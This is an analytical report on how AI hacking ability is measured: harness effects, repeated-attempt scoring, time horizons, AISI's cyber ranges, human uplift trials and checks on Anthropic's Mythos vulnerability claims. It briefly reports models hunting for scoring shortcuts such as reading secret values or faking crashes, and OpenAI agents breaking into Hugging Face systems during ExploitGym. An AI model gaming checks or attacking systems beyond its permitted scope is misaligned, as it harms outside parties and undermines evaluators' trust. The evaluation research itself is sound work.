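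The effect of the harness is less predictable. Lee and Brumley added automatic coaching, which reminded a model to test its work if it seemed stuck and told it to continue if it gave up early. With coaching, GPT-5.5 gained some control inside V8 on 22 flaws, up from 13. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on 8, down from 16, partly because technical failures ended more of its runs early. When Lee and Brumley replaced their own harness with OpenAI's Codex, GPT-5.5 ran its own code using one flaw, which it had not managed before, and the average cost of a run fell from $51 to $10.

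These effects are real but small compared with the difference between models, since Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 flaws with no special help. In the experiment by Riegler and colleagues, almost all the success came from the handmade parts of the harness, but the model was tiny and could do little by itself. Both results make sense if a good harness matters most for helping a weak model succeed at all, and for saving money with a strong one. Either way, comparing two models is safest when both use the same harness or each uses the one that suits it best.

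### Repeated attempts

Many published scores count a task as solved if any one of several attempts succeeds. If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 30 per cent chance of success per attempt has about a 3 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row (0.7 to the tenth power), and so about a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Its score is therefore 30 per cent if the test reports the success rate per attempt, but about 97 per cent if one success in ten attempts counts as a pass.

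But real attempts are rarely independent. A model that misinterprets a problem once will probably do so again. An average score of 30 per cent could mean that the model has a 30 per cent chance of solving every task, so ten attempts at each would solve nearly all of them. It could also mean that the model always solves 30 per cent of the tasks and never solves the rest, so retrying would not help.

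Results on SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering, fall between these extremes. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9 per cent of tasks at the first attempt and 68.7 per cent within four. The formula would give 96 per cent within four if the attempts were independent and every task had the same chance of success. Astra's score rose from 88.0 to 99.2 per cent. On CyScenarioBench, a set of ten multi-stage attack scenarios, Irregular found that Astra succeeded in 59 per cent of attempts on average but solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. Applying the formula therefore requires a success rate for each task, not just an average for the whole test.

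Meta defends counting the best of ten attempts by arguing that real attackers also get many chances. That is true for part of an attack. Someone looking for a flaw in a phone, a router or an open-source program can get a copy and fail a thousand times without the eventual victim noticing. The same applies to building an exploit, as long as the attacker's copy is similar enough to the victim's system. For this work, the best-of-ten figure is the more realistic one, and the main limit is the cost of the failed attempts.

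Once an attacker is working on the victim's own system, failed attempts can be detected. A wrong password counts towards a lockout, a failed exploit may crash a service that someone then investigates, and unusual commands can set off an alarm. Failure has fewer consequences in test environments. In ExploitGym, for example, the model can ask for a fresh copy of the target whenever it breaks something. For a single, well-monitored target, the success rate on one attempt is therefore a better guide to an attacker's chances than the success rate over repeated attempts, though it may still overstate them if the test had no alarms.

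Criminals who do not care which organisation they hack can try another when an attack fails. Zhuo and colleagues argue that each attempt costs so little that AI agents can make this profitable without being expert hackers. The approach works even if the attempts are noticed, as long as the targets do not warn each other quickly enough.

### Time horizons

A percentage score stops being useful once models solve nearly every task. Time horizons are meant to avoid this by measuring the length of task a model can complete, where length is the time a human expert would need. Researchers run a model on tasks of many lengths, fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from task length, and find the length at which the curve crosses a chosen threshold, typically 50 per cent (*Two AI Metrics Diverged*, 2026).

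The curve is usually a logistic function of the logarithm of human time:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t))

Here t is the time the human needs, a reflects how capable the model is, and b sets how sharply its success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent horizon is the value of t at which a equals b·log t. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent horizon of three hours, and each doubling of task length halves its odds of success. At three hours the odds are 1 to 1. At an hour and a half they are 2 to 1, and at 45 minutes they are 4 to 1, which is an 80 per cent chance. The same model therefore has a 50 per cent horizon of three hours and an 80 per cent horizon of 45 minutes. Both figures measure the time a human needs for the task, not how long the model works.

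A model's horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, can grow much faster than its accuracy on single steps. If a task consists of independent steps and a model gets a fraction ε of them wrong, its chance of completing the task without an error falls to 50 per cent at about 0.69/ε steps. That is about 69 steps for a model that gets 99 per cent of steps right, and about 138 for one that gets 99.5 per cent right. Real steps are not independent, since a capable model can notice an error and go back, but the arithmetic shows why modest gains on single steps can produce large gains on whole attacks.

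AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses an 80 per cent threshold and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Over a year, the horizon would grow about 2.8-fold at the slower rate and 5.9-fold at the faster one. AISI put the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, at 16 minutes. A year of growth would raise that to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and to more than an hour and a half at the faster one.

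The 4.7-month figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, but it does depend on the tasks. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of them and used expert estimates for the rest, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI would not say whether this was the start of a faster trend. It had no good way to find out, because Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, and a model's limit can't be located without tasks that it fails.

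Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, made a separate estimate in 2026 with the help of ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the 50 per cent horizon has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 and is around three hours for the best models tested. The general time horizon measured by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has doubled every 131 days (about 4.3 months) since 2023, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Hacking ability thus appears to be growing at roughly the same pace as AI ability on long tasks in general.

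The trend in time horizons is more trustworthy than any single horizon, which can change with the test settings. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus raised the budget from 2 million to 10 million tokens and reran only the tasks the model had failed. At the doubling rate Lyptus estimates, a gain that large would take ten months. Some of it may come from the second attempt rather than the larger budget.

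### Who or what marks the test

Riegler and colleagues, whose AI judge had counted refusals as successful attacks, cite earlier evidence that such judges are unreliable. In that work, researchers removed all the factual content from responses and left only a malicious tone, yet AI judges still counted most of them as successful jailbreaks. A score based on how a response sounds can be badly wrong about harm.

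Most of the hacking benchmarks are less vulnerable to this problem because they require concrete evidence that an attack worked. Lee and Brumley use no AI judge. Their program generates random values for each test, and a model gets credit only if its exploit does something with those values that would be impossible without the claimed level of control. They still had to close loopholes. In early versions, a model could have read the secret values from a file, or faked a crash by making the program exit with the right error code. Models do look for such shortcuts, and OpenAI's agents went much further while running ExploitGym, breaking into systems belonging to Hugging Face, an outside company.

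ExploitGym combines both methods. The flag proves that the model ran unauthorised code, and an AI judge then decides whether it did so through the intended flaw. Wang and colleagues checked two judges against human experts on 58 attempts. One agreed with the experts on all 58 and the other on 56. Whether a model used a particular flaw is a much narrower question than whether a text is harmful, and the judge has the whole record of the attack.

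The judge's decision greatly affects the totals. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags but received credit for 157, and GPT-5.5 captured 210 but received credit for 120. When a flag earned no credit, the model had usually found a different flaw that was easier to exploit. The lower figures are right for comparing how well models exploit a given flaw, but the higher figures are more relevant for judging danger, because a victim would not care which flaw the attacker used.

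### People with and without AI

None of these benchmarks measures uplift, because none compares people who have a model with people who don't. Meta made an early attempt to measure it in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), recruiting 62 of its employees, half of them offensive security experts, to hack for an hour with a search engine and then for an hour with a search engine and Llama 3 405B. This design cannot cleanly separate the model's help from the benefit of an hour's practice.

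Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a better design in *Beyond Automation*. They sorted 40 people into pairs, mainly by their experience of penetration testing, which is hacking with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. In each pair, one randomly chosen person could use Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the other could not use a language model. Everyone had eight hours to attack a copy of the same network. Experts awarded one to eight points for each weakness a participant had actually demonstrated.

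The people with AI scored 65.95 points on average, against 26.75 for those without, and did better than their partners in 18 of the 20 pairs. But the highest score, 158, went to someone working without AI. Everyone broke into the outer, internet-facing part of the network, and 13 of the 20 people with AI also compromised something on the internal network, compared with three of the 20 without.

This effect is much larger than the one RAND found in its trial for AISI, where 2025 models made little measurable difference on complete attack chains. Newer models are a likely reason, but the two studies also differed in their participants, tasks and scoring. The newer study matched participants on testing experience, so its result applies more to people who already know something about hacking than to complete beginners. It also tested only one model on one network.

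Yu and colleagues also let the AI agent attack the network alone. It scored 76 points, more than the average person using the same model, yet it never reached the internal network. It earned points for the many weaknesses it found in the outer part, but those points would have been of little use to an attacker who wanted the records stored inside. The agent had only one run, however, and seven of the 20 people with AI did not reach the internal network either, so its failure does not show that the model could never get there alone.

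The AI also made people less careful about what they attacked. Fifteen of the 20 participants with AI went outside the systems they had permission to test, compared with two of the 20 without. The group with AI made 505 such attempts and the group without made eight. Four people made most of these attempts. A professional tester who did this could lose a client or break the law. Criminals have no permitted scope, but scanning machines at random makes them more likely to be noticed, and participants in the study earned no points for staying hidden.

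## Whether success in a simulated network predicts success in a real one

Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, test whether a model can get from one step of an intrusion to the next, which tests of single tasks do not. Real networks differ from ranges in ways that could make an attack easier or harder, so success in a range does not necessarily mean success in a real network.

### How AISI builds and scores a range

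The designer of a range decides what the imaginary organisation does, which machines it runs, where the attacker starts and what counts as winning. AISI had help from SpecterOps, an American security firm whose staff break into networks for a living. *Cyber Ranges for AI*, a page advertising the firm's ranges, quotes AISI thanking the firm for designing and building the ones it used. In its earlier ranges, AISI also planted a chain of weaknesses leading from the starting point to the goal.

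A planted route guarantees that the test has a solution and lets AISI divide the attack into steps and count them. The Last Ones has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling it completely. In April 2026, AISI gave the strongest models up to 100 million tokens per attempt. It reported how many attempts reached the end and how many steps each model completed on average. The average is more useful for comparing models that never finish.

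But a real intruder has no guarantee that a way in exists, and may not recognise one when they see it. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the American defence contractor Booz Allen, suggests that this can matter a great deal. Its testers asked models to find flaws in two programs without seeing the source code. Models of every kind scored close to the maximum on the first, a small program with a planted flaw. Nine leading models scored zero on the second, a large, widely used type of component with a genuine flaw that nobody had reported. One model analysed the right part of the code and then dismissed it as safe. Only Anthropic's most advanced models identified the flaw, and only Mythos 5 understood it well enough to exploit it. The second program was also much bigger, so the fact that the first flaw was planted does not explain the whole difference in scores. Even so, a model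 that does well on planted flaws may be far worse at finding natural ones.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of its 10 attempts in April 2026, and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it access to them. It would not say whether the model could do the same to well-defended networks.

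Another range, Cooling Tower, simulates an organisation with industrial control systems, the computers that run physical machinery. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but the model got stuck among the ordinary office computers and never reached the industrial part, so its failure is weak evidence about whether it could attack machinery.

*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. No model had finished Cooling Tower before, and one completed run proves that a model can. Success in the simulation doesn't show what would happen at a working plant, where operators may notice a fault and take over by hand.

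The doubling on The Last Ones, from 3 successes to 6, is weak evidence of a difference between the two versions. If they were equally good and the nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts, a split at least as uneven as 3 and 6 would occur 37 per cent of the time (in 68,332 of the 184,756 ways to divide 20 attempts into two groups of ten). This calculation is Fisher's exact test, and the p-value of 0.37 is far above the 0.05 that researchers usually require before they rule out chance.

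The newer version may still be much better, but ten attempts with each version are too few to tell. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 7 to 65 per cent for the first version and from 26 to 88 per cent for the second. If the true rates were 30 and 60 per cent, testers would need more than 40 attempts with each version to have about a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference.

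### Zero Energy

AISI warned in April that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could no longer distinguish between the best models. It then built a series of harder ones in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the designers considered likely threats, had the security reviewed and planted no route through the network. The aim was to find out whether a model could discover its own.

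The company has three directories of accounts and machines, one each for its corporate, management and research networks. Each uses Active Directory, Microsoft's system for controlling who may log in to what. Zorz lists some of the protections. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, which keeps their powerful accounts away from everyday computers. The network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, which makes it harder to tamper with, and security software looks for malicious programs.

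A model starts on an attacker's computer that can reach the network, but it has no username or password for any of the company's accounts. Its goal is to control the Windows machines in the research network. To prove it has succeeded, it must recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for that network's built-in administrator account.

GPT-6.2 Astra did this in all 12 of its runs, held between 10 and 13 November 2026. GPT-6 Astra did it in all 11 of the runs it completed, and an unrelated technical fault ended a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, but AISI cautioned that it might have with more time, more tokens or different instructions, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

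GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's lasted 42.6 hours and cost $429. The five hours reported in some headlines was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Other headlines compared the five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range, but that does not show how long a human attacker would have needed to break into it.

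A larger token budget doesn't seem to explain the success. GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens in its median run, less than Mythos Preview was allowed for each attempt at The Last Ones, an easier range. AISI cannot quantify how much harder Zero Energy is, and the two companies' tokens are not exactly equivalent, but the comparison suggests that the newer model used its tokens more effectively.

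Twelve successes in a row also tell us more than 3 or 6 out of 10. If a model's true success rate is p, and its runs are independent, the chance of n successes in n runs is

p^n

GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy is above about 74 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, because a model that succeeds 73.5 per cent of the time would succeed 12 times in a row only 2.5 per cent of the time. For GPT-6 Astra, with 11 successes, the lower bound is about 72 per cent. The gap with Sol is also unlikely to be luck. Even if Sol had made only three attempts, and the models were equally good, the chance that all the failures would be Sol's would be 1 in 455.

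These figures apply only to Zero Energy. All 12 runs attacked the same network, with the same hidden weaknesses, so a feature that happened to suit the model could have helped in every run. For estimating what share of hardened networks the model could defeat, this is a sample of one. With one success in one trial, the formula gives a lower limit of 2.5 per cent for that share, and this assumes the network was picked at random. Improving the estimate would require runs on other networks rather than more runs on Zero Energy.

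### What made Zero Energy easier or harder than a real network

AISI disclosed many differences between its range and a real company. The table sorts them by their likely effect on an attacker, which is sometimes a matter of judgement.

| Condition in Zero Energy | Likely effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The models' cyber safeguards were off | Easier | Public versions refuse or restrict some of this work |
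| No security team | Easier | Nobody investigated alerts or removed the intruder |
| A fault in the router's settings | Easier | Models could reach internal systems from the start |
| Some Windows protections for passwords were off | Easier | Attackers often depend on stolen login details |
| Software fixes dated from before September 2026 | Easier than a fully updated network | Flaws fixed later were still present |
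| No internet access | Harder | Models could not look up research or download tools |
| No real users | Harder | There was nobody to trick, and no careless habits to exploit |
| No old or forgotten equipment | Harder | There were fewer neglected weaknesses |
| A small network with no cloud services | Either | There were fewer ways in, but less to search |

The router fault matters most for interpreting the result. AISI meant the models to break into the company's outward-facing machines first and work inwards from there. The fault instead let them make their connections look as though they came from inside the network, and so reach protected services and the servers that control logins. Thesis9 reports AISI's view that the models effectively started from "assumed compromise", as though an earlier attack had already gained a foothold.

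The runs are therefore strong evidence about what a model can do once it is inside a network, but weak evidence about whether it can get in. This limitation is less serious because real attackers have other ways to get a foothold, such as sending a phishing email to one employee. The attack would still depend on that step. If an attacker got a foothold in a fifth of the companies they tried, and the model then succeeded every time, the attack would succeed against a fifth of the companies.

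The effect of the missing password protections is harder to judge, because nobody knows whether the models would have found another route with them on. AISI switched the protections off because they did not work well on the range, where virtual machines run inside other virtual machines. Zero Energy's outdated software probably made it more like an ordinary company, since many organisations take weeks or months to install updates.

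Unlike the other conditions, safeguards belong to the attacker's tool rather than the target. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter restrictions on risky security work than the version AISI tested had, and it offers a more permissive version only to approved users. Some requests seem more likely to be refused than others. OpenAI's general model refused when Booz Allen asked it to attack a network stealthily, but a version intended for security work accepted the same task. The Zero Energy runs are therefore a better guide to what approved users, or people who steal a model, could do than to what ordinary customers could do.

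A model that can defeat a tidy simulated network might find a real company's network easier because of its old servers and forgotten accounts, or might waste days searching through them. Zero Energy also had no cloud services, which AISI noted is unusual today.

### AgentCyberRange, an open alternative

Outsiders cannot repeat AISI's experiments without access to the range. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of ranges that anyone can download. The researchers, at Fudan University in Shanghai, built eight imitation company networks with a total of 156 machines, 113 of which are decoys off the route to the goal. A separate set of tasks covers 110 flaws in 15 real web applications, including WordPress, the popular website software.

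In the network tests, a model receives only the address of an entry point. It must break in there and take over as many machines as it can within two hours and 500 steps. A program scores the model by checking whether it left a marker file on each machine. On some machines, leaving the file requires administrator access.

GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex harness, did best of the six systems tested. It completed 31.7 per cent of the network tasks on average, and 43.9 per cent at least once in three attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 15.0 per cent, excluding 12 attempts that ended because it refused to continue. With hints from the researchers about the specific weaknesses, GPT-5.5's average rose to 46.3 per cent.

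The failures involved the sort of clutter that Zero Energy lacked. Models spent many steps on machines with no usable weakness. In one network, they broke into the company's internal wiki but did not search it thoroughly for the login details that would have opened the next system. An AI agent designed for penetration testing failed in the same place. Performance also varied between attempts. GPT-5.5 failed to break into a vulnerable service with a standard hacking tool in one attempt, but got in during another by writing its own exploit.

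The tests behind the 31.7 per cent figure and AISI's 12 out of 12 differ too much for the two results to contradict each other. GPT-5.5 is an older model than Astra or Sol. The two-hour limit would have ended even GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy before it was half finished. Liu and colleagues measured progress across many machines, whereas AISI asked for one result. Liu and colleagues' ranges also do not cover attacks on the kind of Windows network AISI built. Running the Astra models on the open ranges, with a longer time limit, would be a much better comparison.

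Publishing the tasks and solutions lets later models train on them, which can inflate their scores. A closed range avoids this, but outsiders have to trust the people who run it. Using both helps because a model's success on both would be hard to attribute to memorised answers or to a quirk of one institute's test.

### Whether anyone would have noticed

Nobody was trying to stop the models in Zero Energy, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms in AISI's earlier ranges. In a real company, an intruder who needs 15 hours to succeed may have to avoid detection the whole time.

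If a security team had a 10 per cent chance of noticing and removing an intruder in any given hour, about 20 per cent of attacks lasting 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median, would finish before being stopped (0.9 to the power 15.4). The figure would be 57 per cent for attacks as long as that model's fastest run, and about 1 per cent for attacks lasting 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median. The 10 per cent is invented, a real team's chances would vary with what the intruder was doing, and a model told to stay hidden might work differently. But the example shows why the fall in median time could be as important as the perfect score, and why a model with a perfect score in a network without defenders could still do poorly against them.

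The best measurement of evasion, the skill of avoiding security controls, comes from a set of 22 small tests by Irregular. GPT-6 Astra averaged 52 per cent on evasion, against 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, although evasion had by far the most room for improvement of the three skills tested. Astra averaged 100 per cent on attacking networks, up from Sol's 94, and 100 per cent on finding and exploiting flaws, up from Sol's 85. The evasion score is imprecise because the 22 tests are divided among three skills, and such small tests cannot reproduce a team of people following up a suspicious alert. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model that becomes much better at breaking in also becomes better at staying hidden.

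Some of the networks that Liu and colleagues built have security software that deletes suspicious files, and a few also have an AI agent that defends the network by reacting to signs such as repeated failed logins. When the software removed a malicious file, the attacking models altered the file and quickly got back in. They were much worse at avoiding detection, and repeatedly set off honeypots, which are decoy services that exist to reveal intruders. This fits the NCSC's November observation that the AI agents in real attacks were noisy. The main scores combine networks with and without these defences, so readers cannot tell from them how much the defences reduced success.

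Booz Allen also tested 18 models on what it calls a live, defended network. Claude Mythos was the only one to complete the whole attack without being given login details, and it succeeded every time when it started with an employee's stolen login details. A later edition of the report adds newer models and revises some of the rankings. The network's sensors recorded what each model did, so models got no credit for false claims. But the report describes no security team trying to remove the attackers. Booz Allen says that deception and other active defences cut attackers' success by more than 95 per cent in separate tests, but the company sells cyber defence, and the report gives too little detail about those tests to judge the figure.

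How much harder a human security team would make an attack depends on the team. Security Magazine's *Red Team Discoveries Support Organizations in Assessing Risk* (2026) describes two exercises in which human testers from CISA, the US government's cyber security agency, attacked infrastructure organisations at the organisations' request. At one, the security team didn't notice the testers getting into several workstations, gaining wider permissions and moving to other systems. At the other, the team spotted and isolated the first intrusion, so the testers had to continue on the assumption that they had gained access. A model whose activity is easy to detect might have succeeded at the first organisation but lost its access to the second within hours.

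### Two readings of the result, and a test that could decide between them

AISI calls the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling" because it believes the models can probably do more than the range showed. It has also had to raise its forecasts repeatedly during 2026.

The results are convincing as a floor for the model's ability, but they don't set a floor for its success rate against real companies. A model that found its own way through Zero Energy 12 times out of 12 has the skills to do so, and a bigger budget or a human helper could only reveal more skills. But an alert security team or a properly configured router could bring the success rate well below 74 per cent, even if the model's abilities stayed the same.

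Sceptics can also point to Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This may not conflict with AISI's finding, because the two organisations use "hardened" for different things. Irregular's targets are mostly single products, some of which experts have examined for years. Zero Energy is a whole network of such products, where a model can combine several minor weaknesses, and the router fault gave it more of them to try. The two findings could both be right if Astra is better at finding gaps between well-made systems than at breaking the strongest systems.

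The break-in at Hugging Face is some evidence that the skills also work outside a simulated network. But one known success does not give a success rate without a count of the failed attempts.

To settle the question, testers would need to measure success rates on several different networks, with people defending them. They could base the tests on CISA's exercises. A group of organisations could agree to let an AI agent attack their networks, or close copies if the risk of damage were too great. The agent would start with no access to the networks, and the security staff would work as normal without knowing when the attack would come. Human testers would attack the same networks separately, to show whether the agent failed because of the model's limits or because the defences were good. The organisers would record whether the agent reached its goal, how long it took, and whether anyone detected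 and removed it first.

If the agent reached its goal on 12 out of 12 such networks before anyone could stop it, the figure of 74 per cent would describe organisations like those tested, not just repeated attacks on one range. It would then be very hard to argue that range results exaggerate the danger. If the agent reached its goal on the unguarded copies but the security teams regularly removed it from the guarded ones, the sceptics would be right about well-defended companies, though organisations without a security team would have little reason to feel safe.

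AISI plans to answer part of the question with the next version of Zero Energy, which will separately test models starting outside the network and models starting with a foothold inside it. In April it also promised ranges with active monitoring and people or systems that respond to attacks as they happen. Those ranges would help more with the main uncertainty, because the router fault can explain only the models' good start, while the absence of defenders affected every hour that followed.

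## Whether outsiders can check what developers report

Companies that sell AI models also supply much of the evidence about how well those models hack. Outsiders find it especially hard to check how many flaws a model has found and how dangerous it is. Publishing details of the flaws before a fix exists would help attackers, and few outsiders can get the unrestricted version of the model they would need to test its danger properly.

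### The claim that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws

Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of security flaws of high or critical severity, the top two grades. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They put a program and its source code on an isolated computer and asked the model to find a flaw. The model ranked the program's files by how likely they were to contain one, and separate copies then searched the highest-ranked files. Each copy could run the program to test whether a suspected flaw was real. A final copy read the reports and discarded trivial ones.

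People had checked only a small part of the model's findings. Security contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 reports. They gave the same severity grade as the model in 89 per cent of cases and were within one grade in 98 per cent. Carlini and colleagues calculated that, at the same rate of agreement, the remaining findings would include more than a thousand critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones.

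Anthropic sent its most severe findings for human review, so the contractors' verdicts on those 198 reports may be a poor guide to the rest. If the reports were a random sample, the true rate of exact agreement would probably lie between 84 and 93 per cent. Agreement about severity also does not measure accuracy. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* pointed out that the public did not know how often the model had flagged code that was fine. A much angrier blog post, flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, also asked for a list of CVEs, a breakdown by severity and a timeline of disclosures.

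Anthropic could safely have published some of this, such as the number of reports its contractors rejected. It had good reason to withhold the details of the flaws, because more than 99 per cent of them were still unfixed. Fixes were slow partly because the contractors checked each report before Anthropic sent it to the software's maintainers, who then needed time to write and release a fix.

### What later records confirmed

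That April, VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, searched the public CVE catalogue for Anthropic's name. It found 75 records, but 35 described flaws in Anthropic's own tools or connected products. The other 40 credited Anthropic's researchers or their partners, and 28 of those described Firefox flaws that Mozilla had published before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. VulnCheck could tie only one record explicitly to Project Glasswing, the defence programme that Anthropic launched with the model.

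This is weak evidence against Anthropic's claim, because unfixed flaws usually have no public record yet and the organisations that issue CVEs fill in the credits inconsistently. But it shows that outsiders could verify little of the claim at the time.

In May, Anthropic began publishing a ledger of its findings. Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, pointed out that "disclosed" there means Anthropic has told the maintainers about a flaw. The public may still not know about it.

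*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an analysis for VulnCheck, examined the ledger about five months after the launch. Anthropic was then reporting 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 were in the ledger. Maintainers had fixed 202 of these and Anthropic had withdrawn 245, which made Garrity doubt Anthropic's statement that 91.4 per cent of reviewed findings were real. The withdrawals were 9 per cent of the ledger, but about 55 per cent of the entries with a known outcome. The final share withdrawn is probably between these two figures, because withdrawing a report takes less time than writing and releasing a fix.

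Garrity's comparison of severity grades is more damaging. Among the flaws graded by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. Anthropic's contractors had mostly agreed with Claude's grades in April, so the result depends heavily on who does the grading. Maintainers usually know better than a contractor whether an attacker can reach the faulty code, but they may be reluctant to call their own software critically flawed.

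By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) was reporting these totals on its disclosure dashboard:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without an outside review, in some cases at the maintainers' request, so the table does not show a simple sequence. "Valid" is also defined broadly here, and includes flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because attackers can rarely reach the code. Anthropic considers the number of fixes a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one.

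The November figures make it very likely that Anthropic's models have found thousands of real flaws. They do not confirm that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious ones by April, because they combine several Claude models, every grade of severity and a full year of searching. If maintainers graded half of the 6,009 valid findings high or critical, which is about the share Garrity found, there would be around 3,000 serious flaws, which would fit the April claim. This estimate assumes that the findings maintainers have not yet graded resemble the ones they have.

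### Whether ordinary models could have found the same flaws

Even if the flaws are real, finding them may not require a special model. AISLE, Semgrep and Vidoc Security, which all sell tools for finding software flaws, tested this with models that were already publicly available, using the same two flaws that Anthropic had publicised. One was a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that let a stranger on the network take full control of certain servers. The other was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. It depended on a subtle arithmetic error and let an attacker crash machines remotely.

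Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes the AISLE test that Newport cited. In that test, each model received only the faulty function (a short, self-contained piece of code) and some background. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) compared results for single functions with results for whole files. In Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, each model received a file and divided it into parts, and separate agents then examined each part.

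| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISLE | The faulty function | All 8 models found it | 1 of 8 models explained it fully |
| Semgrep | The faulty function | 3 leading models found it every time | 3 of 5 models explained it fully, once each in 8 attempts (not counting an answer that went on to call the code safe) |
| Semgrep | The whole file | No fully correct answer in 40 attempts | No fully correct answer in 40 attempts |
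| Vidoc Security | The whole file, examined in parts | Both models found it in 3 of 3 attempts | Claude Opus 4.6 found it in 3 of 3 attempts, GPT-5.4 in none |

Semgrep concluded that finding a flaw is far harder than recognising one someone has already located. Its results support this, but Vidoc's suggest that public models could do more than Semgrep's simple prompt showed. Claude Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file attempts and found it in all three of Vidoc's.

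Vidoc still chose files that it knew contained a flaw. It said scanning each file cost under $30, similar to the cost of the one Anthropic run that found the OpenBSD flaw (under $50). But Anthropic did not know in advance which run would succeed, and it paid for a thousand of them, for just under $20,000 in total. Vidoc's models also failed to fully reproduce two of the five cases it tried, in the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL.

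Searching a whole program also produces many more false alarms. Suppose that 1 function in 1,000 has a serious flaw, and that a model flags 95 per cent of the flawed functions and 10 per cent of the sound ones. In a program with 100,000 functions, 100 are flawed and the model flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,990 of the 99,900 sound functions. Only 95 of its 10,085 alarms are real, so someone would have to check about 106 alarms for every real flaw.

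In general, if p is the share of functions that are flawed, s the share of flawed functions that the model flags and f the share of sound functions that it flags, the share of alarms that are real is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

If the same model examined a set of functions of which half were flawed, about 90 per cent of its alarms would be real. This would be because someone else had already done most of the searching, not because the model was better. A test like AISLE's, in which every function contains a flaw, cannot measure false alarms.

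Fort later tested the models for false alarms, after a reader reported that one of the small models still saw a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code. He gave six models the repaired function three times each, and they wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 attempts. All six had found the flaw in the original code every time. Repaired code is an unusually hard test because it closely resembles the faulty version, and the models would probably raise fewer false alarms about ordinary code. Still, a perfect detection score means little without the false-alarm rate, because a model that flags nearly everything will also catch nearly every flaw.

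A good harness can remove many of the false alarms. clearbluejar, a security blog, describes running two small open-weight models over about 50 FreeBSD files. The search found the known flaw along with 30 false alarms. An extra check for whether an attacker could reach the suspect code reduced the false alarms to five and kept the real flaw. The result is promising, although the blogger knew which flaw the filter had to keep. Fort likewise argues, about AISLE's product, that the system around a model matters more than the model.

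None of these tests reproduced the other half of Anthropic's claim, that Mythos Preview could build working exploits without help. Vidoc did not attempt Anthropic's full exploit, and Fort only asked models to describe how they would build one. In Anthropic's own comparison, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, while Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts. Both models were tested without the browser's sandbox.

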